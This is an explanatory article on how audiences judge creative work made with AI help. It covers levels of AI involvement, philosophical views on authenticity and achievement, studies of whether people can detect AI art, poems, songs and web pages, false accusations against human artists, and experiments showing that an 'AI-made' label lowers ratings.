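# How audiences judge creative work made with AI help

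## What are people judging when they call a work impressive or authentic?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce pictures, stories, songs and working programs from written descriptions. Psychologists, computer scientists and marketing researchers study whether audiences recognise such work, whether they rate it lower once they know where it came from, and what they think of the person who presents it. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers ask.

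Suppose a programmer shows the same note-taking program to two audiences. She tells the first that she spent a year writing it, and the second that an AI wrote it in an afternoon from her instructions. The program works the same way for both, but the second audience will probably be less impressed. Some may also say that the program is not really hers, or even that it is worse.

### Four judgements

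Audience reactions to a work involve four different judgements. Quality is how well the work serves its purpose, such as whether a note-taking program saves notes, finds them again and does not crash. Impressiveness is how much of a feat the work was to make, given who made it and the means they used. Authenticity is whether the work is what it appears to be and really comes from the person it seems to come from, though theorists divide this further. Credit is the share of praise or blame each contributor deserves.

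Each of these four judgments can change while the other three stay the same. If the programmer corrects a mistyped character that had been deleting notes, the program becomes much better, and nothing else about it changes. If the first audience learns that she was fourteen when she wrote it, the achievement is greater, but the program is no better. If she had advertised it as the tool she uses every day, and it turns out that she keeps her own notes on paper, the work loses some authenticity but none of its quality. If the audience notices a second programmer's name, which had been on the opening screen all along, he gets part of the credit, although she hid nothing and the program was just as hard to write.

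Telling people that "an AI wrote it" can change all four judgments at once, so a study that asks only "how much do you like it?" is hard to interpret. People may give a lower score because they expect bugs, because they feel the programmer has not earned her praise, or because of the effort heuristic, the habit of rating a work higher when one believes it took more time and labour.

Even before AI, credit for a work did not depend on making it by hand. An essay from the public radio station KNKX (2013) gives several examples: Le Corbusier did not have to construct a building himself for it to express his accomplishment, assistants did much of the labour in the workshops of Titian, Rembrandt and Rubens, and nobody seriously expects that Jeff Koons made the steel balloon dog that had just sold for close to $60 million. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, the philosopher Sherri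 Irvin (2005) argues that authorship rests on responsibility. Artists are ultimately responsible for the aims they pursue through a work, whereas the nature of forgery sets a forger's central aims in advance. On that view, the programmer who decided what her program should do has some claim to it even if she typed none of the code, though this doesn't settle whether anyone should be impressed.

### From spell-checking to vibe coding

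"AI helped" can mean anything from correcting a comma to writing an entire novel. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-level scale of AI involvement, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Nothing | A story written without AI tools |
| 1, Automation | Routine refinement | Spell-checking, cleaning up a sound recording |
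| 2, Brainstorming | Ideas, outlines or summaries, from which a person makes the work | An essay written from a chatbot's outline |
| 3, Moderate AI | Parts that are not the main focus | Generated scenery at the edge of a picture |
| 4, Major AI | Central or substantial parts, on the scale of a human co-author | A generated main figure in a picture |
| 5, Full AI | The whole work, from prompts | An image from the generator Midjourney |

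Two broader terms are enough for most purposes. In AI-assisted work, a person uses AI in part and makes some of the choices or does some of the making. In AI-generated work, an AI system produces most or all of the final form from a person's instructions. Levels 1 to 3 are AI-assisted, though few people would use that term for spell-checked work. Level 5 is AI-generated, and Level 4 could be either.

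Vibe coding does not fit neatly on this scale. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for a way of making software in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it, and pasted error messages back in without comment. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defended this narrow meaning against people who applied the term to all programming with AI. Willison bases the distinction on how much the person understood. If they have reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, he calls the result software development, even if the AI wrote all of it. Goumiri and colleagues would still put that program at Level 5, because their scale measures how much the AI produced and places a wholly generated text there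 regardless of any human editing afterwards.

Because of disagreements like this, Xexéo (2026) concludes in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that "no single scale can capture the relevant distinctions". An AI may have edited a paragraph that a person wrote, drafted one that a person then checked in full, or produced one through a long conversation in which the person kept firm control. Xexéo would record generation, evaluation and control separately. Other researchers have sorted AI involvement by originality, effort and initiative, and *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that their schemes also differ.

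The lower end of the range is just as disputed. Goumiri and colleagues put a grammar checker such as Grammarly at Level 1, but put asking a chatbot to lightly edit a paragraph for spelling, grammar, clarity and conciseness at Level 3, although the two jobs overlap a great deal. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI disclosure on social media, one participant regarded using AI to remove an object from a photograph as routine editing, because a person can get a similar result by hand in Photoshop. Platforms offer little guidance. Only 9 of 40 explicitly defined AI-generated content or related concepts, according to a count cited in the same study.

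European regulators have already changed their minds about which uses of AI need a label. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on their systems' output, except for "standard editing". Under the draft guidelines of 8 May 2026, as summarised by the law firm Covington (2026), AI translation and the colouring of black-and-white pictures were substantive changes that needed a mark. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published ten weeks later, exempted both. Summaries still need a mark, and so does removing an object from a picture if that changes the picture's meaning. The duty doesn't cover source code, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, so the note-taking program would not need a mark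 even if an AI had written all of it.

Software projects that ask contributors to declare their use of AI have the same trouble with definitions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 AI policies and often found vague thresholds such as "significant" or "meaningful" use. The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, however, presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. Contributors to kornia must label their code human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but the maintainers concede that the boundary between assisted and generated can be fuzzy and promise not to penalise anyone over it. The maintainers of picoclaw use "mostly human-written" both for people who took an AI's suggestions and for people who used no AI.

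Goumiri and colleagues give a mixed work the highest level that any part of it reaches. A video game with hand-written code and hand-made 3D models therefore gets a 4 if an AI composed the background music. A buyer who sees only the 4 cannot tell which part it refers to.

Even Willison now finds his own boundary hard to keep. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he reported that he had stopped reviewing every line the tools wrote as they became more reliable, including in code for serious use. He also wrote that a long history of saved changes, a good introductory page and automated tests used to be fair evidence that somebody had taken care. He can now produce all of that in half an hour, and it "looks identical" to a project that took real attention. He wrote that it may even be as good, but he cannot tell by looking, so he would rather know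 that somebody has used the program for a couple of weeks.

### The object and the achievement

Forgery raises a version of this problem for philosophers of art. If nobody can see the difference between a Vermeer and a fake, why should anybody care which one is on the wall? Arthur Koestler thought that people who cared were confused or snobbish. Denis Dutton replied in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that a work is both an object to look at or listen to and an achievement, something a person did within particular limits. He imagines a listener who is dazzled by a pianist's speed in a recording of Liszt, then learns that engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring a feat of playing that never took place. We can enjoy the shape of a piece of driftwood, Dutton writes, but we admire a Schubert song partly for how Schubert handled the problems of setting Goethe's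 poem to music. Dutton argues that forgery is wrong because of its "misrepresentation of achievement", which a correct description would fix. The engineer may deserve admiration too, as an engineer. Dutton also reports a remark by the philosopher Kendall Walton that fits the second audience's reaction rather well: if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because the result is "too easy to be impressive".

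Nelson Goodman asked instead what makes something a genuine instance of a work. For a painting, that depends partly on its history. Only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains, and even a perfect copy is not. For a novel, the text is enough, whoever wrote it down. A program is also a text, so by Goodman's test both audiences saw the same work. Some later philosophers would disagree, since they identify the work with the making of it; *The agency in art* cites one theory on which a work is a type of act and another on which it is a particular action. Goodman still thought that history was relevant to how we look at a work. He argued that an original and a seemingly perfect fake already differ aesthetically because we might later discover a visible difference between them. The encyclopedia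 entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that this conflates an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one. Dutton's argument escapes the objection because it does not depend on anyone ever seeing or hearing a difference, but he offers it as a claim about the concept of art, not about psychology. Experiments can show whether audiences change their verdict when they learn how a work was made, but not whether that change is justified.

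### How researchers study audiences

In a blind comparison, people judge works without being told who made them. A researcher might give fifty volunteers two note-taking programs, one written by hand and one generated by AI, and ask which they prefer. This is a good way to compare quality, but people often guess a work's origin, and the guess (the perceived authorship) can affect the rating whether or not it is correct. The choice of works can also skew the result, for example if the researcher compares the best twenty of a thousand AI pictures with twenty ordinary human ones. Blind comparisons reveal little about how impressive people find a work or how much credit they think its maker deserves, because the volunteers do not know what anybody did.

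In a label experiment, the researcher randomly assigns participants to see "made by a person" or "made by AI" beside the same picture or program. With large enough groups, any difference in the average ratings, known as the label effect, must come from the words. This design gives the clearest evidence of cause, and the researcher can measure all four judgements by asking about each. But the setting is artificial. Participants attend to a label they might have scrolled past at home, they spend none of their own money, and some will guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly. When the same person rates works under both labels, the contrast may exaggerate the effect. The label "made by AI" also leaves each participant to imagine how much the AI did.

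The alternative is to observe real behaviour, such as sales, plays, votes on a forum, or the share of proposed code changes that a project accepts. People are then spending their own money and time, but nobody has assigned the labels at random. If programs whose authors admit to using AI get fewer votes, the voters may dislike AI, or the programs may be duller, or their authors may be unknown newcomers. Authors who do not disclose their AI use will look like non-users in the data. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded, such as price. Behaviour also does not separate the four judgements, since a person may buy a program that does not impress them.

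Studies of choices usually report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40% of the first audience would install the program and 30% of the second would, the gap is ten percentage points. The second share is also 25 percent lower than the first, because ten is a quarter of forty, so it is worth checking which figure a headline uses.

Ratings need a different measure, because half a point means much more on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose the first audience rates the program's impressiveness at 5.0 on a seven-point scale and the second at 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups:

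d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.5 = 0.4

By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.4, the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each audience, the one who heard about the year of work gives the higher rating about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The effect size also depends on how spread out the ratings are, so with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same 0.6-point gap would give a d of 0.6.

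## Can people tell when AI made something, and what do they go by?

In 1964 A. Michael Noll of Bell Telephone Laboratories programmed an IBM computer to imitate *Composition With Lines*, Piet Mondrian's 1917 painting of short vertical and horizontal black bars. Mondrian had placed his bars with care, but Noll's program scattered its bars at random within a circle and shortened those near the top to match the painting. Noll showed 100 people photocopies of both pictures, so that print quality would not reveal the answer, and asked which one the computer had made and which one they preferred. Only 28% identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it, as Noll reported in *Human or Machine* (1966).

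Only 28% of the people in Noll's study correctly identified the computer-made picture. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the low score means that most of them were following a wrong rule. Noll found that clerks, typists and secretaries expected a computer to produce something mechanical and orderly, and took randomness as a sign of human creativity. Most of them therefore attributed the Mondrian to the computer, and only 13% were right. Engineers and other technical staff did better, at 35%, but still worse than chance.

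All but two of the subjects worked at Bell Laboratories, few had any artistic training, and Noll used only one pair of pictures, so his percentages may not generalize. He also found no link between which picture people preferred and which they attributed to the computer, but later researchers found a strong link using far more people and pictures.

### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked his readers which ones a human had made. Human artists had made 24 of them, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations, and the other 26 were AI-generated. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60%, according to *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* Participants called the human pictures human 63% of the time, but they also called the AI pictures human 42% of the time.

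Alexander deliberately made the test hard. He excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the glossy "house style" of the image generator DALL-E, which most people already recognised. He also excluded human-made pictures with legible text or tangled wrestling poses, which generators of the time could not produce. His result therefore applies to subtle differences in style and quality, and people probably did better with the ordinary AI pictures they saw online that year. The critic Max Read objected that the quiz measured how people react to a series of image files without context, which is not how they react to art. Lantz endorses this objection in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*.

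Participants relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. He estimates that, if shown equal numbers of human and AI works, they would have judged 75% of nineteenth-century paintings to be human, but only 31% of digital art. Only one of the Impressionist paintings was by a human, Paul Gauguin, and it was the only one they did not judge to be human. Sixty percent thought that AI had made *The Apotheosis of Homer*, an 1827 painting by Ingres. Alexander blames the lettering on the temple, which spells "Homer" in Greek but looks like gibberish to an English reader.

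Some people were better than others at spotting AI pictures. Professional artists averaged 66%, only about six points above the overall average, so they still misjudged roughly one picture in three. Professional artists who hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which is almost impossible by luck. One of Alexander's friends, a digital artist, explained how she had spotted an AI picture of a ruined gateway that he particularly liked: "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them." She said the gateway's ornaments did not look like a worn-down version of anything, whereas a human artist who doesn't know what a detail should be will leave it vague.

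### Why favourites look human

Alexander also asked participants to name their favourite picture, and the two most popular choices were both AI-generated. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed his published data to find out how liking a picture relates to perceived authorship. The 9,152 people who had named a favourite and also judged who made it called that picture human 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for everyone else judging the same pictures.

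This comparison could mislead, because some people call nearly everything human and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues removed both influences with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

JudgedHuman = β × Favourite + person + picture + error

People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made rather than AI-made if it was the one they liked best. This estimate accounts for how often each person calls pictures human and how human each picture looks to people in general. For example, if those two factors imply a 50% chance that someone will call a picture human, the chance is about 72% when that picture is their favourite.

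People were more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was one of their favourites. This held for all 50 pictures, and the difference was nearly the same for AI-generated pictures (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so recognising good human work cannot explain it. People were about 21 points more accurate on human-made favourites than on other human-made pictures, and about 21 points less accurate on AI-generated favourites than on other AI pictures. Liking a picture did not help people identify the human-made ones, since AI pictures made up 52% of the set and 56% of the favourites.

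Chen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the association between favouring a picture and judging it human. A person who loves old paintings may call all of them human, so the researchers compared each favourite only with pictures that tended to get the same verdicts from the same people. The association fell, but only to 19 or 20 points. People may also love famous paintings and know who painted them, but the association was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before. Among participants who mainly looked for errors, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, it was 23.4 points, about as strong as among those who said they judged good or creative art to be human.

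Participants also rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1, the most negative, to 5, the most positive.

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-generated favourite | Of those, believed a human made it | Association (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 24.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 24.7 |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 22.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 21.0 |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 16.6 |

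Among the participants who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, only slightly fewer than if they had picked at random. Of those, 80% believed a human had made it. Yet this group had the highest overall accuracy of the five, at 63.9%.

Part of the reason is that the hostile participants chose different pictures. Other people judged the hostile participants' AI-generated favourites to be human-made 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the favourites of AI art's admirers. But even when both groups chose the same favourite, the most hostile participants were 8.9 points more likely than the most positive to believe that a human had made it. These people may be tired of bad AI pictures that all look alike, which Alexander had kept out of the test, and he did not conclude that they were fooling themselves about their taste.

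### Does liking come first, or belief?

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the association. One is that people's beliefs about who made a picture affect how much they enjoy it. People rate a work lower when it is labelled as AI-made, and merely suspecting that AI made it may have the same effect. This would explain why the association is strongest among people who dislike AI art. It also fits the order of the questions, because participants named a favourite after judging all 50 pictures and may have chosen from those they had already judged to be human-made.

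Enjoying a picture could also lead people to believe a human made it, if they assume that a picture that moves them must come from somebody with something to express. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. It doesn't depend on disliking AI, so it would explain why the association is still 16.6 points among the people who rate AI art most highly. Some participants reasoned this way in writing. Fewer than 2% of the written explanations mentioned something like beauty, soul or meaning, but when they did, the verdict was "human" 80% of the time.

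A third possibility is that something else leads people both to like a picture and to attribute it to a person. They might sense a deliberate intention in it, for example. Finally, people may just want their answers to be consistent, and feel awkward about picking a favourite that they have said was made by AI.

The data can't settle this question because no one experimentally varied what participants liked or believed. The regression controls for each person's general habits and each picture's general appearance, but not for what a particular person sees in a particular picture. The results by opinion are also ambiguous, because people who admire AI art may still prefer human work, and the survey did not ask whether they do.

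Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the first two explanations. Psychologists had already found that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives, until somebody points out what caused the mood. Researchers could likewise give viewers an unrelated source of pleasure and remind half of them of it. If people use pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the association between enjoying a work and thinking a human made it, but it should make little difference if believing a human made the work is what drives enjoyment.

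### Poems

In an experiment on poetry, readers rated each poem before they judged who wrote it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery first showed ten poems to 1,634 people, according to the press release *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*. Famous poets had written five, and ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date, had written the other five in the style of such poets. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which. The five poems they were least likely to attribute to a human were all by real poets, according to Nature Asia.

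In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery told some of them that a human had written the poems, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing. The 230 people in the third group gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for how good they were, and the human poems 4.18. They then judged that humans had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones.

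According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*, Porter and Machery suspect that the AI poems appealed to readers because they were simple and easy to follow. Readers may also have found the human poets' work difficult and mistaken it for incoherent machine writing. Noll's clerks had made the opposite mistake, assuming that the more orderly picture was the computer's. In both cases, people relied on assumptions about what machines produce that didn't fit the particular machine involved.

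The computer scientist Ernest Davis denied that the AI poems were good in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The ratings don't prove him wrong, because the human poets in the second experiment included Chaucer and T. S. Eliot, and a reader who can't follow a poem will probably rate it low whatever its merits.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the third group's answers and found the same pattern as with the pictures. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that they judged it human was 11.5 percentage points higher, with almost no difference between AI poems (11.7) and human ones (11.4). These readers had not chosen a favourite from works they had already called human, which rules out one version of the belief-first explanation. But a reader can suspect who wrote a poem from its first line and rate it accordingly, and the consent page had described the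 study as being about perceptions of authorship. The size of the effect also gives the belief-first explanation some support. Readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI, and telling people who wrote the poems made a similar difference of 0.81 points.

### Songs

The best-known figure about AI music is that 97% of people cannot tell it from human-made music. It comes from an October 2025 survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which the research firm Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer. Participants heard two AI-generated songs and one real one, and 97% "failed" (Deezer, 2025). All three were rock tracks, and the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

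The 97% failure rate includes listeners who judged two of the three songs correctly, as the journalist Terrence O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time, producing a failure rate of 87.5%. Only 3% passed, fewer than guessing would predict, which suggests that something about these particular songs misled people. O'Brien played the same three songs to ten people. One of them got all three right, and the group judged 43% of the tracks correctly. Several told him that one AI song was so terrible that they assumed it was a trap and guessed it was real. Three songs are too few to represent all music, and Deezer has an interest in the result because it promotes its own system for detecting and tagging AI tracks.

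Listeners have also scored near chance in smaller tests. The journalist James O'Donnell generated songs with AI in 12 genres, matched them with similar songs by people, and quizzed his colleagues at MIT Technology Review on which were which. They averaged 46%, according to Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025), and were wrong more often than right in some genres, especially instrumental ones.

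In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful experiment, pairing AI songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates such generators. Each listener heard two random pairs and two pairs that a computer had matched for similarity. To screen out inattentive listeners, the researchers added a final pair of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song identified as not human in its first line. They kept only the 308 listeners who passed this check and knew none of the other songs.

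When these listeners picked the AI song from a random pair, they were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time when the two songs were similar, presumably because fewer irrelevant differences got in the way, and 75% of the time when the similar songs had lyrics. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services, while older listeners did worse. Listeners mostly cited the singing and the lyrics as their reasons, and those who focused on vocals or technical aspects were more often right. Users had posted the AI songs between July 2023 and February 2025, so those cues may be less useful with newer generators.

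In everyday listening, people hear one song at a time, among unrelated ones, which is more like the random pairs. They rarely hear an AI song next to a closely matched human one.

### Web pages

Visitors to a new program usually see its website before its code, and many have begun to look for signs of AI there. One developer's friends keep a shared log of the signs of vibe-coded websites, according to eieio.games' *Legibility of effort*. Adrian Krebs noticed that many projects on Show HN, the section of the forum Hacker News where people present things they have made, gave him a "generic sterile feeling". He tried to turn that impression into a measurement in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*.

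Krebs asked designers what they took as signs of AI design. They mentioned the typeface Inter in large centred headlines, a shade he calls "VibeCode Purple", permanent dark mode with grey text, and rows of identical cards with an icon at the top. One told him that a coloured border down the left side of a box was almost as reliable a sign as the em-dash is in text. He then wrote a script that opened the pages of 1,590 recent Show HN submissions and checked their code for 16 such patterns. It found four or more on 22% of the pages, two or three on 32%, and one or none on 46%.

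Krebs checked some results by hand and estimated that perhaps 5 to 10% were false positives. But he had no independent record of which pages AI had designed, so nobody knows how many of the 347 high-scoring sites really were AI work. Human designers use the same ready-made components, and Krebs recalls that before AI "everything looked like Bootstrap", a popular kit of website parts. Anyone who has read the list of signs can also easily remove them, for example by telling the AI to avoid purple.

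People may correctly judge that AI made a web page but wrongly assume that it also made the program the page advertises. A programmer could spend a year writing a note-taking program by hand and then ask an AI for a website to advertise it. Krebs's script would flag her site, and a visitor who knows the signs might dismiss her program too.

### False accusations

Detection errors do the most harm when most of the work is human-made. In Alexander's AI Art Turing Test, participants mistook human pictures for AI 37% of the time and correctly identified AI pictures 58% of the time. Suppose a forum moderator with the same error rates checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated. The moderator would remove 58 AI pictures and 333 of the 900 human ones, so about 85% of the removals would be mistakes. Real moderators probably do better, because Alexander chose pictures that were hard to tell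 apart, but even a much lower error rate would lead them to remove many human pictures when most pictures are human-made.

Readers also mistake human prose for AI writing. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, human raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI. The raters thought 12 were a mixture of human and AI writing, and they attributed 13 of the other 18 to AI. The sample is small, but mistakes like these could hurt a student or job applicant who wrote without AI.

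Software that claims to detect AI can make an accusation look more authoritative. In June 2024, the illustrator Johanna Tarkela protested after a "detection site" flagged her work as AI-made and people repeated the result as fact. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), she asked accusers to look up an artist's portfolio first. She wrote that it's "no fun to work on your craft for decades" and then hear that a machine made the result.

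Offering evidence does not always help artists accused of using AI. In December 2022 the digital artist Minh Anh Nguyen Hoang, who works as Ben Moran, posted an illustration called *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a large Reddit art forum. The moderators removed it under a rule against "memes, AI, filters, or other low quality work" and permanently banned Moran, according to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*. The picture had taken about a month, and Moran offered to send the layered working files, according to Artnet News. A moderator replied, "I don't believe you", and added that it made no difference, because the design looked so obviously like AI. The moderator told Moran to find another style, since nobody would believe the denial and "the AI can do better in seconds what might take you hours". Many digital artists publicly supported Moran,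 but the moderators did not write again, according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*.

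## How much does saying "AI made this" lower the rating of a work?

In most experiments that vary the label on a work, people rate the same work lower when told that AI made it. The drop is usually small for liking and beauty, and larger for profundity, skill and price. People also tend to think that a human made their favourite picture, but only label experiments can test whether beliefs about who made a work change how much people like it.

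### A label experiment from start to finish

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) took 30 paintings, all made by AI, from the website Artbreeder. Half showed recognisable figures or objects, and half were abstract. The researchers recruited 150 people online and dropped one who gave the same answer throughout. For each person, they randomly labelled about half of the paintings "human-created" and the rest "AI-created". Across participants, every painting appeared under both labels.

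Participants rated each painting from 1 to 5 on liking, beauty, profundity and monetary value. They also had to say which label it carried, and the researchers discarded the 113 of 4,470 responses that gave the wrong label.

The AI label only slightly lowered ratings of liking (d = 0.17) and beauty (0.22). It lowered ratings of profundity more (0.47) and worth the most (0.61). A person might reasonably price an AI picture lower while enjoying it just as much, because anyone can generate another in a few seconds.

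A second study of 148 other people used the same paintings and found an average gap in liking of 0.24 points. This time participants also rated how much each painting moved them, how much it meant to them personally, how much of a story they could imagine in it, and how much time and effort they thought it had taken. Bellaiche and colleagues then estimated the gap in liking between the two labels for paintings with equal scores on the other ratings that mattered:

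human label − AI label = −0.28 + 0.12 × effort − 0.09 × story

People rated effort and story from 1 to 5. If a painting scores 3 for story and 5 for effort, people like it 0.05 points more under the human label than under the AI label, but if its effort score is 2, they like it 0.31 points less under the human label. At most levels of effort, the AI label didn't lower how much people liked a painting once the other ratings were equal. The overall gap must have come largely from people giving AI-labelled paintings lower scores for things like effort and meaning.

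That does not prove that seeing less effort made people like a painting less. Participants gave a painting all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who already likes a painting may rate the effort behind it more highly. According to the abstract of *Humans versus AI*, story and effort changed the label's effect only on ratings of liking and beauty. The size of its effect on ratings of profundity and worth depended on whether participants had a positive attitude to AI.

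### The average across experiments

Not every early experiment found a label effect. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. De Rooij searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 in which people viewed visual art and were told that AI had made it (Dolan, 2026, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*). He compared their responses with responses to art labeled as human-made or left unlabeled.

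De Rooij extracted 191 effect sizes. In the abstract, he sorts 159 of them into three groups from a psychological model of how people experience art.

| Type of judgement | Examples | Evidence | Average label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Colour, brightness, shape | 6 studies, 16 effects | Small, negative |
| Emotional | Beauty, awe, liking | 27 studies, 94 effects | Small, negative |
| Meaning-related | Intent, skill, profundity, creativity | 26 studies, 49 effects | Moderate, negative |

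All three averages are statistically significant, and they match the pattern in Bellaiche's study of paintings, where the label lowered ratings of profundity more than ratings of beauty. The sensory result is the most surprising because it suggests that a label can make a picture look less colourful, but it rests on only six studies. Colour ratings also don't directly measure what viewers see, since people who like a picture less may mark it down on every question.

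De Rooij also found that the size of the bias varied with participants' age, the art style, the source of the images and the setting. Dolan reports that the bias was stronger among older participants, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. The bias against pictures of recognisable things was weaker than the bias against abstract art in judgements of meaning, but stronger in emotional judgements.

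Individual experiments do not always fit these trends. Bellaiche and colleagues found no link with age in their first study, and the label had a larger effect on ratings of profundity for works with recognisable subjects than for abstract works, the reverse of de Rooij's result. Because studies differ in many ways at once, a moderator in a meta-analysis may reflect some other difference between them. For example, researchers often test students in laboratories and recruit older people online, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of setting.

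Even after accounting for the moderators, de Rooij found variation between studies that chance could not explain. He concludes that the bias is probably not a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. The label's effect could range from slight to severe, so the variation does not show that the label often has no effect. But it does make the average an unreliable forecast for a particular picture and audience.

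*Descriptive Statistics*, which reports the results of a broader meta-analysis, covers 440 effects of AI labels from articles published between 2002 and 2023, most of them on subjects such as management, investing and healthcare. On average, the AI label lowered people's responses by 0.21 standard deviations. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study of this kind would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to +0.78, so in some settings people respond better to the AI label than to the human one.

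### Does AI work lose, or does human work gain?

People might rate work labelled as AI-made below work labelled as human-made because the AI label lowers ratings or because the human label raises them. A team at Columbia University investigated this in six experiments with 2,965 people between 2017 and 2023. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half by established artists and half by AI in the same styles, with randomly assigned labels. They rated pictures 0.18 points lower on a seven-point scale when the label named AI. The largest drops were in how expensive (0.45) and how skilful (0.30) the pictures seemed. More than 70% said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

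In the second experiment, some participants saw every picture labelled as AI-made, and others saw no labels. The AI-labelled pictures still seemed cheaper and less skilful, but participants no longer rated them as significantly less colourful or complex.

The team then showed people two paintings in turn. Participants thought the second painting, which had a human label, was more creative if the first had an AI label than if the first also had a human label. This contrast effect appeared in an experiment with 789 people and again in a representative sample of 709 Americans, and participants' opinions of AI did not explain it. So when a study shows each person both labels, part of the gap comes from people rating the human-labeled work higher than they otherwise would. This is consistent with the averages in *Descriptive Statistics*, where the effect is −0.38 in studies where each person sees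 both labels and −0.19 in studies where each person sees only one.

Contrast cannot be the whole explanation. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed 316 Americans one picture each, made with Midjourney. Half read that AI had made it, and half that the artist was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956 and educated at Dartmouth College. Average appreciation, which covered beauty and being moved, was 4.32 out of 7 when the picture was labeled as AI and 4.93 when it was credited to Baker (d = 0.47).

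The Columbia team compared the AI label with no label, while Malecki and colleagues compared it with a named artist who had a biography. That may be why only Malecki and colleagues found a clear difference in appreciation when each person saw a single label. The biography may account for some of that difference, although the researchers kept it short to limit this. Compared with another 154 people who saw no picture, those who saw one supposed AI picture did not have significantly different views about whether AI has a mind, whether it is a threat or whether art is a good career.

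In the Columbia team's last experiment, 527 people rated a painting they believed an artist had made together with an AI program. They valued it less than a painting with a human label and more than one with an AI label. Compared with the human label, the AI label cut the estimated price by 62% and the estimated working time by 77%. Participants thought the artist had done 54% of the shared work if they had just seen an AI-labelled painting, compared with 37% if they had just seen a human-labelled one.

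The label for the joint painting described the AI as able to imagine and paint by itself. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an independent artist like this, whereas artists typically use it more like a material. He thinks presenting it as independent may provoke a stronger reaction than ordinary AI-assisted work would. *Descriptive Statistics* offers some support for this, though mostly from outside art. The average effect is −0.28 for highly autonomous systems. For systems with limited autonomy it is −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

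### What changes the size of the effect

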